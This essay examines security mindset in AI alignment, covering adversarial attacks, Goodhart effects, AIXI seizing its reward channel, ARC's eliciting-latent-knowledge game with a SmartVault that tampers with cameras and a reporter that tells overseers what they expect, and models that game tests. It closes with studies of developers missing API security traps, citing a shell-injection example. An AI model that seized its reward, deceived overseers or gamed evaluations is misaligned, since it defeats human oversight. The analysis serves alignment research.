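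All of this assumes that future inputs come from the same population as the tests. Suppose the system's true failure rate is one in a billion, 3,000 times better than the tests could establish. Ordinary users would cause about one failure in a billion uses. But someone who finds an input that reliably triggers the failure can send it a thousand times and cause a thousand failures. The rule of three doesn't limit how often this happens, because it applies to randomly sampled inputs and this person is choosing the input deliberately.

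The company could hire people to attack the system instead, but attack results are harder to interpret. Uesato and colleagues explain that the average loss on random test cases is equally likely to err in either direction, whereas the damage done by a particular attack can understate the worst possible damage but never overstate it. Suppose a tester tries 50 random word changes on each junk message. He will find the one bad change for about three of the 60 vulnerable messages, so he will report an adversarial risk of 0.06 when the true figure is 0.63. Uesato and colleagues call this shortfall *obscurity*, and they found gaps at least as wide in published defences for image classifiers.

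When few or no attacks succeed, the system may be strong or the tester may not have looked very hard. The success rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

### "There exists" and "for all"

The same difficulty lies behind Arbital's contrast between bridge engineers and cryptographers. Arbital labels the engineer's problem $\Sigma_1$ and the cryptographer's $\Sigma_2$, terms from mathematical logic for ranking statements by how "there exists" and "for all" alternate in them. Someone can confirm a true $\Sigma_1$ statement by trying candidates until one passes a check. With a $\Sigma_2$ statement, even someone who has the right candidate can't finish checking it case by case, because there is always another attack to try.

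Arbital applies these labels only "metaphorically". The formal definitions deal with statements about whole numbers, where "for all" covers infinitely many cases. Real attackers have limited time, and a cipher with a fixed key length has finitely many keys, so no theorem about $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ implies that ciphers are harder to design than bridges.

For neural networks, there is a literal version. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, studied classifiers built from sums, multiplication by constants and an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. They compared the difficulty of two questions:

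- Is there an altered input, within a given distance of the original, that changes the classifier's answer? This is the attacker's question.
- Is there a setting of the classifier's parameters such that no altered input within that distance changes its answer? This is the question for someone training a robust classifier.

The attacker's question is *NP-complete*. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every NP-complete problem, but the attacker can quickly check a proposed answer by running the classifier on the altered input. The trainer's question belongs to a class called $\Sigma_2^P$, which most complexity theorists believe is strictly harder. If they are right, even a machine that could answer the attacker's question instantly would not make the trainer's question easy. This holds even if the classifier only has to be robust around a single input.

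Practical robust training has the same structure. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a search for the parameters that minimise the adversarial risk, and each step of that search includes another search for the worst change to each input. Minimising over parameters corresponds to "there exists", and maximising the loss over changes corresponds to "for all".

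Marro and Lombardi's theorem concerns the hardest possible classifiers, which they construct to encode logic puzzles. They don't estimate how often such classifiers turn up in practice. They conjecture that the gap in difficulty between attack and defence exists in practice too, citing the long record of broken defences.

Marro and Lombardi's other result is more encouraging for defenders. The trainer is at a disadvantage because she has to commit to her parameters before she knows which input will arrive. Their defence, Counter-Attack, waits for the input and then searches for a nearby one that gets a different answer. If there is one, the classifier's answer isn't trustworthy. To get past the defence, an attacker needs a misclassified input whose neighbours all get the same wrong answer, so he now has to solve the "there exists, for all" problem. Running an exact version of the defence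 is itself NP-hard, and Marro and Lombardi offer it only as a proof of concept. Still, it is a good example of deep security, because it moves the harder search from the defender to the attacker.

### Goodhart's law

A search can also do damage when nobody is attacking. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The usual examples involve people gaming a statistic, but picking the option with the highest score is enough to cause the problem.

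Suppose an AI system proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the system carries out the plan with the highest score. Out of every 10,000 plans, 9,999 have a real worth spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the grader scores them correctly. The remaining plan is worth nothing, but it happens to exploit a flaw in the grader and scores 1,000.

| Plans compared | Chance that the winner exploits the flaw | Average real worth of the winner |
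|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 91 |
| 100 | 1% | 98 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 37 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01 |

The grader is equally accurate in every row, and a tester who checked it on random plans would find it right 99.99 percent of the time. Going from 1 plan to 10 and then to 100 improves the results a great deal, so an engineer could reasonably decide to search harder. But by 10,000 plans, most of the winning plans are worthless.

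Errors in a score don't always do this much harm. Suppose instead that a plan's real worth and the grader's error follow independent bell curves, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 1,000 scores will average about 4.6, half from real worth and half from the grader's error. The chosen plan is therefore worth about 2.3 on average, which is less than its score but still much better than a typical plan, and searching through more plans keeps improving the result on average.

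*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes how to correct this kind of exaggeration by using Bayes' rule to combine each score with prior expectations before choosing. In the bell-curve example, that means halving every score. But the person making the correction has to know how uncertain the scores are. Someone who knew that worthless plans sometimes score 1,000 could discard any score above 100. The harm comes from errors that nobody has thought of, so the habit of asking what could be wrong with the grader matters more as the search becomes more thorough.

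Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at MIRI, made the general argument in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). He considers a million numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A number picked at random has about a 0.003 percent chance of being above 4, but the largest of the million is almost certain to exceed 4.

Garrabrant's other example shows that strong selection also magnifies small mistakes in the target. He draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. With only ten numbers, the winner is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1, and using 0.501 instead of 0.499 barely changes the odds. With a million numbers, the winner is almost certainly near 1, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. Using 0.501 instead makes the winner almost certainly near 0.

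Garrabrant concludes that people who build systems under strong optimization pressure need a mathematician's concern for the difference between 99.99 percent and 100 percent. He doesn't apply this standard everywhere. The number 82,000 uses only the digits 0 and 1 in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5, and nobody has proved that no number above 1 does so in bases 2 through 6. Searches up to 2,000 digits have found none, and rough probability estimates suggest that none exist. Garrabrant would rather bet the world on that than accept a 1 percent chance of destroying it. The probability estimate is good enough for him here because no process is selecting numbers to make him lose. For AI, he wants the kind of understanding that engineers have of steam engines and rockets, but doesn't demand proof of safety.

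One commenter on the essay pointed out a gap in its argument, which is that optimization makes strange cases matter only if they are among the best solutions, or if ignoring them leaves a weakness that something can exploit. Whether either is true depends on the problem. In the table, the flawed plans score 1,000. If they scored 50 instead, the grader would be wrong just as often, but a hard search would almost never choose them. So we need to know how likely the search is to choose the cases a measure gets wrong, as well as how often the measure is wrong.

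### How strong the search is

These calculations assume a search strength and don't show how strong the search is in any particular AI system. A system that drafts three plans and picks one belongs near the top of the table, where the flaw hardly matters. A training run is harder to place. It makes a long series of small adjustments, each in a direction that should improve the score, so counting the steps would understate the strength of the search, as counting random nudges does for images. But it covers only a tiny part of the possible models and may stop far from the highest score. Alignment researchers disagree about whether to treat training as an adversary.

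Even strong searches don't always end in disaster. Another reader of Garrabrant's essay observed that people often optimise against each other and still keep each other in check fairly well, without any deep theory of how humans work. The reader doubted this would last against something vastly smarter than people, but thought people might be able to keep the balance as AI systems improve.

Engineers can measure some of this directly by letting a system search harder in stages and checking whether its real results keep up with its scores. This is worth doing, but it only covers the search strengths they try. In the example with the flawed grader, a check at 100 plans would probably find no problem, and the results would be the best so far.

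## Worst-case reasoning in alignment research and the objections to it

Nobody knows how hard a future AI system will search. Some alignment researchers therefore assume that it will search very well. They look for the worst thing it could find and reject any design that allows it, which applies security mindset to designs that mostly exist only on paper. Critics reply that alignment researchers have no enemy to outwit until somebody builds a misaligned system, and that habits from computer security will mislead them in the meantime.

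### AIXI and its reward channel

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general agent, made a good early target because Hutter defined it exactly. At step $k$, the agent chooses its action by this rule:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big(r_k+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $q$ is a computer program that might describe how the world works, and $U$ is an idealised computer that runs it. The last sum covers every program that would produce the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ if the agent took the actions $a$, and gives more weight to programs with a shorter length $\ell(q)$, measured in bits. The agent uses these weights to predict where each plan would lead, adds up the rewards from now until the final step $m$, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total. No real computer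 could do this, because it would have to consider every possible program.

AIXI's formula includes the rewards but not the people who send them. As Nick Hay pointed out, AIXI would therefore get more reward by taking over the reward channel than by pleasing its creators.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIXI's creators can send it up to 1 unit of reward a day, and that it would earn 0.9 a day by doing what they want. It could instead spend 100 days trying to take control of the reward channel, earning nothing, and then send itself 1 a day until the end. If the attempt fails, it earns nothing. With 500 days left, obeying earns 450 and taking the channel earns at most 400, so AIXI obeys. With 10,000 days left, obeying earns 9,000 and a successful takeover earns 9,900, so AIXI obeys only if its chance of success is below about 91 percent.

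AIXI's goal is the same in both cases. Creators who tested it over short periods, or while it was too weak to have much of a chance, would see an obedient machine. Hay only had to ask what AIXI would do if it had an excellent chance, without estimating any of these numbers.

Arbital adds that anyone who says an objective will lead to a certain result is also claiming that every other possible result scores lower. Hutter pictured AIXI's creators training it with rewards, so he was implicitly claiming that no plan would earn it more reward than pleasing them. A single exception was enough to refute that.

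### The builder-breaker game

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this kind of criticism into a procedure at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Eliciting latent knowledge* presents it as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train an AI and a breaker describes a situation where the method would fail.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor has learned to forecast what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. The SmartVault tries out many sequences on the predictor and carries out one whose forecast video looks good to people. If the sequence is too complicated for anyone to follow, people can't tell whether the video shows the diamond on its pedestal because the SmartVault stopped a thief, or because its actions put a fake there or tampered with the camera.

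The predictor must in some sense "know" which of these happened, or it could not have forecast the video correctly. The builder's task is to make the system report what it knows.

A round of the game goes like this:

1. The builder proposes adding a *reporter*, a second output that answers questions in words and shares the predictor's internal work. People can't label the hard cases reliably, so they train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can see what happened. The builder hopes that it will go on answering honestly in the hard cases.
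2. The breaker describes a test case. Suppose the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and people reason with a different one. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, and a person's might have a single variable for whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country.
3. The builder describes the reporter he hopes to get, the *direct translator*. It looks up what the predictor has worked out about each point in space and converts this into the person's terms.
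4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead, the *human simulator*. It takes the forecast video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story makes no sense, or that training would produce the direct translator after all.

The table shows what the two reporters would say if someone asked whether the diamond is still there.

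| Situation | Truth | Person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens (training) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft by a weak AI (training) | No | No | No | No |
| Undetectable swap (after training) | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters agree on every case that people can label, so they get the same training score. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes.

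Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on and translating may be the most natural way to answer. But they have no argument that it must, so the breaker wins. The breaker has to show that the model understood the question, gave a plainly wrong answer and knew better, but not that real predictors use Bayes nets or that the failure is likely. A diamond replaced by a fake meets this standard, but a dispute over what counts as tampering would not.

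In the next round, the builder has a human operator try to fool other people by tampering with the vault, and the operator, who knows what he did, writes the labels. Suppose there are 100 software flaws in the camera that a person might think of. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. Training would now penalize a reporter that imitated the observer. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates someone who has checked all 100. That reporter does as well in training as the direct translator but would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

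The builder then adds AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. The breaker answers that *gradient descent*, the automatic adjustment of a network's parameters during training, may acquire some knowledge more efficiently than any form of science that people can follow. If so, the SmartVault could still know more than the people training it, whatever resources they could practically devote to learning.

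The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another attempt, in which a builder might reward reporters whose answers vary more or respond more to changes inside the predictor. The breaker suggests a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random number to pick a story that fits the video. Its answers would vary and depend on the predictor but would not reflect what the predictor knows.

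These stories show that the proposals aren't guaranteed to work, but not that they would fail. An engineer with a real SmartVault would also want to know which kind of reporter is usually produced by training, and the game isn't designed to determine that.

### Why work on the worst case

Christiano defended worst-case reasoning in *My research methodology* (2021). He calls an AI *egregiously misaligned* if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method produces such an AI probably depends on facts about how neural networks learn that nobody knows yet. He therefore looks for methods that would avoid this outcome whatever those facts turn out to be, and drops a method as soon as he can tell a plausible story in which it fails.

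Finding a method that works even in the worst case sounds harder than finding one that usually works, and Christiano accepts that it may be impossible. But he thinks it could be easier in some ways. Inventing one story of failure takes less time than measuring how a method behaves in practice, and researchers can test the method on toy cases because it is supposed to handle them too. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, he and his colleagues worry that a method that relies on people being able to outsmart the AI could work until the AI reaches roughly human level and fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another.

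Christiano's standard for a plausible story is loose, but he does reject some stories. One was about an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms, and so never forms concepts such as "person" that its developers could ask about. He realised that this story contradicts itself, because the AI would have to simulate every atom of the computer it runs on. He then found a version without this flaw, in which the AI uses concepts that are simpler than people's but still alien to them, and went back to looking for a better method.

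A reader commenting on the essay ranked standards for accepting a scheme. A developer could accept one after telling a story about how it works or, more strictly, after failing to think of any plausible way it could break. The strictest standard, which the reader associated with MIRI, also requires a written argument from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true. Christiano replied that he would start on such an argument only after trying for a while to find a story of failure and not finding one. His method therefore starts with something like ordinary paranoia and leaves the explicit safety argument for later.

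He put the chance of finding a method that survives this treatment at 25 to 50 percent, largely on intuition. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that theory would contribute no big insights and only experiments would matter. He expected the practical work to be far larger even if the theory succeeded, so he recommended doing both at once.

Christiano compares his method to early cryptography, in which researchers began with stories about how somebody might learn a secret and only later turned them into exact definitions. The comparison is a partial answer to critics who may say that nobody would trust a bridge designed this way. However, it is easier to argue over whether a story of AI failure makes sense, because nobody can describe a whole world completely, while a cryptographer can completely specify an attack.

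### Reasons that need no enemy

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst, two of which he had been confusing.

One reason to assume the worst case is that a misaligned AI is optimising against you. If ten clever people check its plans, it will probably find a harmful one that they miss. Shlegeris agrees with Yudkowsky that it's no comfort that only a tiny fraction of possible plans are harmful.

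Another reason for worst-case reasoning is that most of the available options are bad, even though nothing is choosing the bad ones on purpose. Some researchers argue that training can reach more deceptive models than robustly aligned ones. If they are right, training will probably produce a deceptive model simply because there are more of them. If half the models that training could reach were aligned, developers would have an even chance of getting an aligned one.

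Suppose a misaligned AI has 100 ways to get through a set of safety checks, and its developers block 90 of them. They may have gained almost nothing, because the AI can use one of the other ten. But if a change to the training data cuts the share of misaligned models from 10 percent to 1 percent, the developers are ten times less likely to get a misaligned model. Shlegeris had been treating training as if it were the adversary, so that even a rare bad model was enough to reject a method. He now thinks what matters is how common such models are.

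Other reasons concern where to put one's effort. Cryptographers assume that somebody reads every message, not because they believe it but because a method that works under that assumption also works without it. Alignment researchers can ignore helpful tools or international agreements for the same reason. They may also want to work where their effort makes the most difference. Shlegeris suggests a model in which the chance of success, $P$, depends on the gap between progress $s$ and difficulty $d$:

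$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-d)}} \qquad\qquad \frac{dP}{ds}=P(1-P)$$

The second formula gives the benefit of a little more progress. This benefit is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50 percent and about 0.01 when the chance is 1 or 99 percent. Optimists should therefore prepare for worse worlds than they expect, and pessimists for better ones.

Small risks can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join the team that labels training data and poison it, but he can imagine about 100 equally plausible scenarios. If each had a 1 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 63 percent.

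Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested asking whether an argument gives a reason to *believe* that things will go badly or a reason to *work on* the cases where they do. This distinction answers many complaints that a scenario is far-fetched, because such complaints can count against a prediction, and the breaker in ARC's game isn't predicting that the scenario will happen.

One objection to worst-case reasoning is that the worst case is hopeless. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a researcher who had written a doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions predicted that most such assumptions would make alignment impossible. In machine learning, for example, no method can learn the right answers for unseen cases if those answers could be anything. The researcher preferred assumptions based on experiments and expected many of them to hold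 all the way to AGI. Another commenter pointed out that the result depends on the goal. Predicting everything correctly in the worst case is impossible, but it may be possible to build a robot that doesn't deliberately murder its owner. Worst-case reasoning is more promising for narrow goals like this, though nobody has shown that even this one can be achieved.

### The laws of training are not "thinking back"

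Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, made a detailed case against the security analogy in 2023. One of his arguments is that a computer security defence that works 99 percent of the time will soon stop almost nothing, because attackers learn which attacks get through. An alignment technique that gives a model good values 99 percent of the time will stay at 99 percent, he argued, because the laws that govern training won't change to defeat it.

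Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, and that users attack models, for example by tricking chatbots into breaking their rules. But he thought that a model that doesn't exist yet can't interfere with the research meant to prevent it. In his view, researchers should try not to create hostile systems, and that task is not a contest with an enemy. Pope acknowledged that Yudkowsky has the same aim, but Yudkowsky thinks it is much harder to achieve.

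Pope also denied that a model needs to withstand every attack to have good values. He argued that torture or starvation could make even a very moral person act badly, but that a moral person tries to stay out of such situations. An AI could likewise recognise inputs that might corrupt it and avoid them.

In the discussion of his post, Pope said that the real task is to build an AI that doesn't game its instructions. He thought researchers had already made enormous progress on this, mostly by using models pretrained on large amounts of data, which are better at inferring what people want from incomplete instructions. One commenter agreed that training is neutral but answered that it still searches possible programs for one that scores well on the chosen data, and that the program it finds may itself reason. Developers choose the data and the measure of success before that program exists, so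 they need to ask at that point what else could score well. On this view, most choices produce misaligned systems, and finding one that doesn't takes security mindset.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many of the choices developers might make would lead to a misaligned model. A commenter on Christiano's essay similarly argued that most possible bridge designs would fall down, but new bridges can be expected to stand because engineers don't choose designs at random. Another commenter replied that someone first has to know how to design a bridge that stands, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for advanced AI.

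Pope is right that training doesn't adapt to defeat alignment techniques, and Shlegeris had reached much the same conclusion two years earlier. But Pope's 99 percent holds only if developers don't accidentally select for misaligned models. Suppose 1 percent of training runs produce a misaligned model, and a company trains 20 models and releases the one with the best test results. The chance that at least one of the 20 is misaligned is 18 percent. If misaligned models score no better than the others, the company will still release one only 1 percent of the time. But if they score best, perhaps because they work out what the testers want to see, it will release one 18 percent of the time.

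### Networks that tolerate mistakes

Pope and others also argue that intuitions from security don't apply to neural networks because the networks tolerate changes so well. If you flip one bit in a computer program, it may well crash, but you can delete random parameters from a language model with little effect. Researchers can also make a network much larger and expect it to work better, whereas engineers couldn't expect that from doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks.

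Security protocols are especially fragile. Pope's example is the salt that a computer attaches to a password before hashing it. If a programmer hashes the password first and attaches the salt afterwards, a thief can remove the salt and look up the hash in a list of common passwords' hashes. This change in order makes the protection nearly useless, and Pope doubts that alignment techniques are this fragile.

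But tolerance of random damage is an average-case property. The calculation about noisy images showed that a classifier can withstand nearly all random changes and still fail on a much smaller one chosen to cause an error. So a network's tolerance of deleted parameters is weak evidence about whether an attacker, or a search for high scores, could make it fail.

Neural networks' tolerance for errors can also hide problems. A crash alerts the programmer that something is wrong, but a chatbot that makes a factual error keeps writing fluent sentences. A network that had learned a subtly wrong goal might work just as smoothly.

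The argument still counts against the fear that developers must get every detail of training right. If small training errors usually make a network slightly worse instead of useless or hostile, developers will have more room for trial and error than cryptographers do. They may not have that room if the model hides its mistakes.

### Living with some fraud

Businesses routinely accept security failures because preventing them would cost more. Suppose a payment company earns $30 million a year in fees and loses $4 million to fraud. A stricter check would halve the fraud but drive away a tenth of its customers. The company would save $2 million and lose $3 million in fees, so it is better off without the check.

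A critic of Yudkowsky's second dialogue pointed out that PayPal succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud, even though its founders hadn't expected fraud to be a problem. The critic implied that they might not have qualified to start if security mindset had been a requirement. Paul Graham, a start-up investor, has likewise advised founders to ignore heavy-duty security at first, because an early product is mainly a way of finding out what users want.

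These examples work because the losses are limited and the company survives to learn from them. PayPal could see each fraud and change its system. Nobody could do that after an AI had permanently escaped human control, so the argument applies much better to a customer service chatbot than to the kind of system Yudkowsky has in mind. An Arbital article describes asking a security professional how to build an operating system that will stay unhackable for a century with the fate of the world at stake, and suggests that the right answer is "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that."

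High stakes alone don't determine what researchers should work on, however. A commenter on the Arbital entry, who described his disagreements with MIRI as relatively mild, observed that researchers are choosing which cause of failure to work on, not choosing between extra work and failure. Some safety proposals would make AI systems 100 times as expensive to run, so developers would probably not use them. Others have flaws that only a very capable system would exploit. He preferred to fix the obvious obstacles first and become more cautious once researchers knew which approaches were workable. He thought this would also have been sensible in the early days of cryptography, when people first needed some practical way to communicate in secret.

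This seems to me the best of the cost arguments, since it doesn't require the losses to be small. It does depend on having time to become cautious later. The commenter expected to have that time because he found predictions of very sudden progress implausible, but someone who expects sudden progress should be less willing to wait.

The same critic who raised PayPal also disputed Coral's claim that everything an attacker can reach must be robust. The Qubes operating system runs programs in separate compartments, so its security depends mainly on the small piece of software that keeps them apart. This is a good correction to the idea that every part must be flawless, and also an example of what Yudkowsky calls deep security, because the designers reduced the amount of software they had to rely on.

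### Deciding whether a proposal is broken

Schneier asks what a security expert has broken. Pope objects that alignment researchers often can't agree on whether they have broken anything. People can check whether an attack on software got the data, but they argue about the assumptions behind a thought experiment about AI.

His example is a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard for aligning superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky objected that an AI built this way might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubted that Hibbard's scheme would work but thought the objection proved little, because it assumes that a trained AI will try to maximise its reward. In his view, rewards during training shape how an AI thinks without necessarily becoming its goal.

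Hay's criticism of AIXI is decisive because AIXI maximises reward by definition. A neural network trained with rewards is not defined that way, and might learn to value the task, its trainers' approval, the reward itself or something else. AIXI shows that a designer can overlook a disastrous consequence of his own formula, but not that trained networks will seize their reward channels.

Critics also worry that security consultants have an incentive to list every way a system could fail, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the ones that didn't. Security researchers partly correct for this by demanding a *proof of concept*, a working demonstration of the attack. Worst-case reasoning about future AI can rarely meet that standard, and people who read only failure scenarios may come to think failure more likely than it is.

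In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a broader version of this complaint. They argue that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies instead of evidence. It is fair to demand evidence for a prediction that everyone will die. The demand applies less to the stories in ARC's game, which are meant to expose gaps in a proposal and which players can sometimes refute on paper, as Christiano did with his simulated atoms.

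Security mindset, the habit of asking how things fail, doesn't show that advanced AI will be hard to control. The case for that rests on separate claims, such as that people struggle to specify what they want and that many different goals would lead an AI to seek power. Someone who accepts those claims has a reason to adopt the mindset, but using the mindset to prove them would be circular.

### Searches that ought to find nothing

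Yudkowsky's main reply to the objection that there is no enemy is that the presence of a powerful search matters more than whether anyone intends harm. Arbital's rule, based on this idea, is that developers shouldn't have an AI run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, even if they expect it to find nothing. Developers can detect such searches with the Omni Test, in which they consider what an AI would do if it knew everything and could do anything.

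With 500 days left, AIXI obeys its creators only because it calculates that a takeover wouldn't get it more reward. If it could take over instantly and was certain to succeed, it would get a reward of 10,000 over 10,000 days instead of 9,000 for obeying, so it fails the Omni Test. We can see that this is a bad design without deciding whether AIXI counts as an enemy or how likely it is to succeed.

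The rule is demanding. Few people would pass the Omni Test, yet we trust one another, partly because nobody is omnipotent and other people can step in. Arbital replies that we design AIs but not people, so there is no reason to accept the risk. An AI might also pass the test without perfect values. One suggestion is that an AI uncertain about its goal would avoid extreme actions, because strange and extreme outcomes are good for only a few of the goals it might have.

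The larger difficulty is that developers write a neural network's training procedure, not its goals, and the resulting network may or may not search for ways to take control. Arbital's rule is easy to follow for an agent like AIXI, whose formula specifies the search. For a trained network, developers would first have to find out what it searches for, and asking it may not help if it has learned to give the answers people expect.

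## Whether programming ability and experience predict security skill

Yudkowsky doubts that talent alone will lead engineers to ask what a trained network searches for. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, his second dialogue, illustrates this with Mr. Topaz, whose project has raised a hundred million dollars to build trading drones. The drones will fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods at prices calculated by machine learning. Amber, an investor, worries that somebody will trick them into giving away money. Topaz replies that of course nobody will program the drones to give money to just anyone.

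Coral thinks this reply shows that Topaz pictures only how the drones could work as he intends. Amber objects that Topaz can't be stupid, because he has made real advances in drone technology. Coral answers that security mindset is a separate talent and that no level of genius guarantees even ordinary paranoia.

Her only evidence is that the internet is insecure, and she weakens it later in the conversation by saying that making a novel system secure takes at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. Even a company staffed entirely by people with security mindset might decide not to spend that time. Settling the question requires evidence about individual people.

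### What separable skills would look like

Finding a few brilliant engineers who are hopeless at security would prove little, because people can be good at one skill and bad at another even when the two usually go together. If both abilities follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.7, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, about one in twenty of the top tenth of programmers would still be below average at security. If the correlation were 0.2, more than one in three would be. An employer who hired only excellent programmers would therefore be taking a large risk if the correlation were 0.2, but would mostly get adequate security thinkers if it were 0.7.

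One way to study whether programming ability predicts security skill is to test the same people on both and see how closely the scores agree. Both tests have to be reliable, since unreliable tests will disagree even if they measure the same thing. Contests such as Build It, Break It, Fix It, in which teams write programs and then attack one another's, can supply both scores for the same teams. However, teams choose to enter, so they may not be typical of programmers, and teammates may divide the building and breaking between them, so a team's two scores may reflect different people's skills.

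The other way to test whether security skill is distinct from programming skill is to train people in one and check whether the other improves. If a course made people much better at finding security holes but no better at programming, or the reverse, that would be stronger evidence that the skills are distinct than a low correlation between them.

### Puzzles with hidden traps

Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *API Blindspots*, recruited 109 Java developers, 70 professionals and 39 students. They told the developers that the study was about how people interpret and reason about code, and didn't mention security. Each developer read six short programs. Four used an *API function* (ready-made code that programmers call instead of writing their own) with a known security trap, which the researchers call a blindspot. The other two used harmless functions.

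One trap puzzle contains a method that changes the date on a server by pasting the text it receives into a Windows command. The text "10-12-2015" changes the date, while "10-12-2015 && shutdown /s" also turns the server off. The researchers asked what would happen if somebody supplied arbitrary text. The correct answer, out of five, was that the method might do more than change the date.

*Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (Brun, Lin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study with 129 Python developers and 22 new puzzles. In one puzzle, a program asks the user for a file name and reports whether the file exists. In older versions of Python, the function that reads the user's answer also runs it as code, so a user could enter a command that shows the date or deletes files.

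The Java developers solved 46 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 29 percent of the trap puzzles, while the Python developers solved 74 and 36 percent. In both studies, developers rated the trap puzzles about as difficult, clear and familiar as the ordinary ones, so most of them apparently didn't notice anything wrong.

Neither team found that experience helped. In the Java study, Oliveira and colleagues compared developers' scores on the trap puzzles with their self-reported years of programming, knowledge of 17 technical subjects, and skill in Java. None of the three predicted the scores. Brun and colleagues got the same result for Python. Their *Bayes factors*, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, strongly favoured no effect.

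This result seems to fit Coral's view, but Oliveira and colleagues also found that experience didn't predict scores on the *ordinary* puzzles. So their measures of experience failed to predict who could read plain Java code, which is part of what people mean by programming ability. The finding may show only that years of work and self-ratings are poor measures of ability. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Acar and colleagues with active GitHub users, in which being a professional likewise predicted neither how secure their code was nor how well it worked.

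The estimates are also imprecise. In the Java study, the odds ratio for years of programming was 0.81, where 1 means no relationship, but the 95 percent range ran from 0.15 to 4.45. More experience might have more than quadrupled a developer's odds of a better score or cut them by 85 percent. Experience also varied little, with professionals averaging 6.3 years of programming and students 5.8.

A score out of four is a rough measure of anyone's skill. A developer with a 29 percent chance on each trap puzzle will get none right about a quarter of the time and at least two right about a third of the time. Oliveira and colleagues estimated how much developers really differ, and a rough calculation from their figure suggests that about 70 percent of the variation in trap scores was luck. The remaining share, about 0.28, is the test's *reliability*, and it shrinks any correlation the researchers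 could observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}}\qquad\qquad 0.5\times\sqrt{0.28}\approx 0.26$$

With 109 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant. The researchers would therefore probably have detected a true correlation of 0.5 between experience and noticing traps, but they would usually have missed one of 0.3, which would have appeared as 0.16 in their data. So the puzzle studies are decent evidence against a strong link, but weak evidence against a modest one.

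### Memory, personality and reflection

Long-term memory, rather than experience, might predict who spots the traps. Brun and colleagues gave the Python developers seven cognitive tests, covering abilities such as reasoning, working memory and processing speed. Developers who could recall more words from a list after a delay also solved more trap puzzles, but none of the other six tests predicted performance. The researchers suggest that a good long-term memory helps people recall past encounters with the same function.

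If that is right, spotting a trap depends partly on remembering it, which is closer to ordinary knowledge than to a special way of thinking. It is odd, though, that memory for past encounters helps when having had more of them does not. The result may also be due to chance, since its p-value was 0.02 and seven tests have roughly a 13 percent chance of producing at least one p-value that low when there are no real effects. The Java study can't settle the question because faulty audio recordings forced Oliveira and colleagues to drop the same memory test.

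In the Java study, developers who scored higher on openness, a personality trait associated with curiosity and imagination, solved more trap puzzles. This fits Schneier's picture of security professionals who can't help wondering what else a product could do. However, Brun and colleagues found no such effect among Python developers.

In *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots*, Ivory, Towse and colleagues (2026) gave 37 freelance Python programmers eight of Brun and colleagues' puzzles each, six with traps. They expected people who think slowly and deliberately to do better than people who go with their first intuition. As in the earlier studies, the traps made puzzles harder, cutting the odds of a right answer by a factor of about 3.5. But answers to a questionnaire on rational and intuitive decision-making didn't predict puzzle scores to a statistically significant degree.

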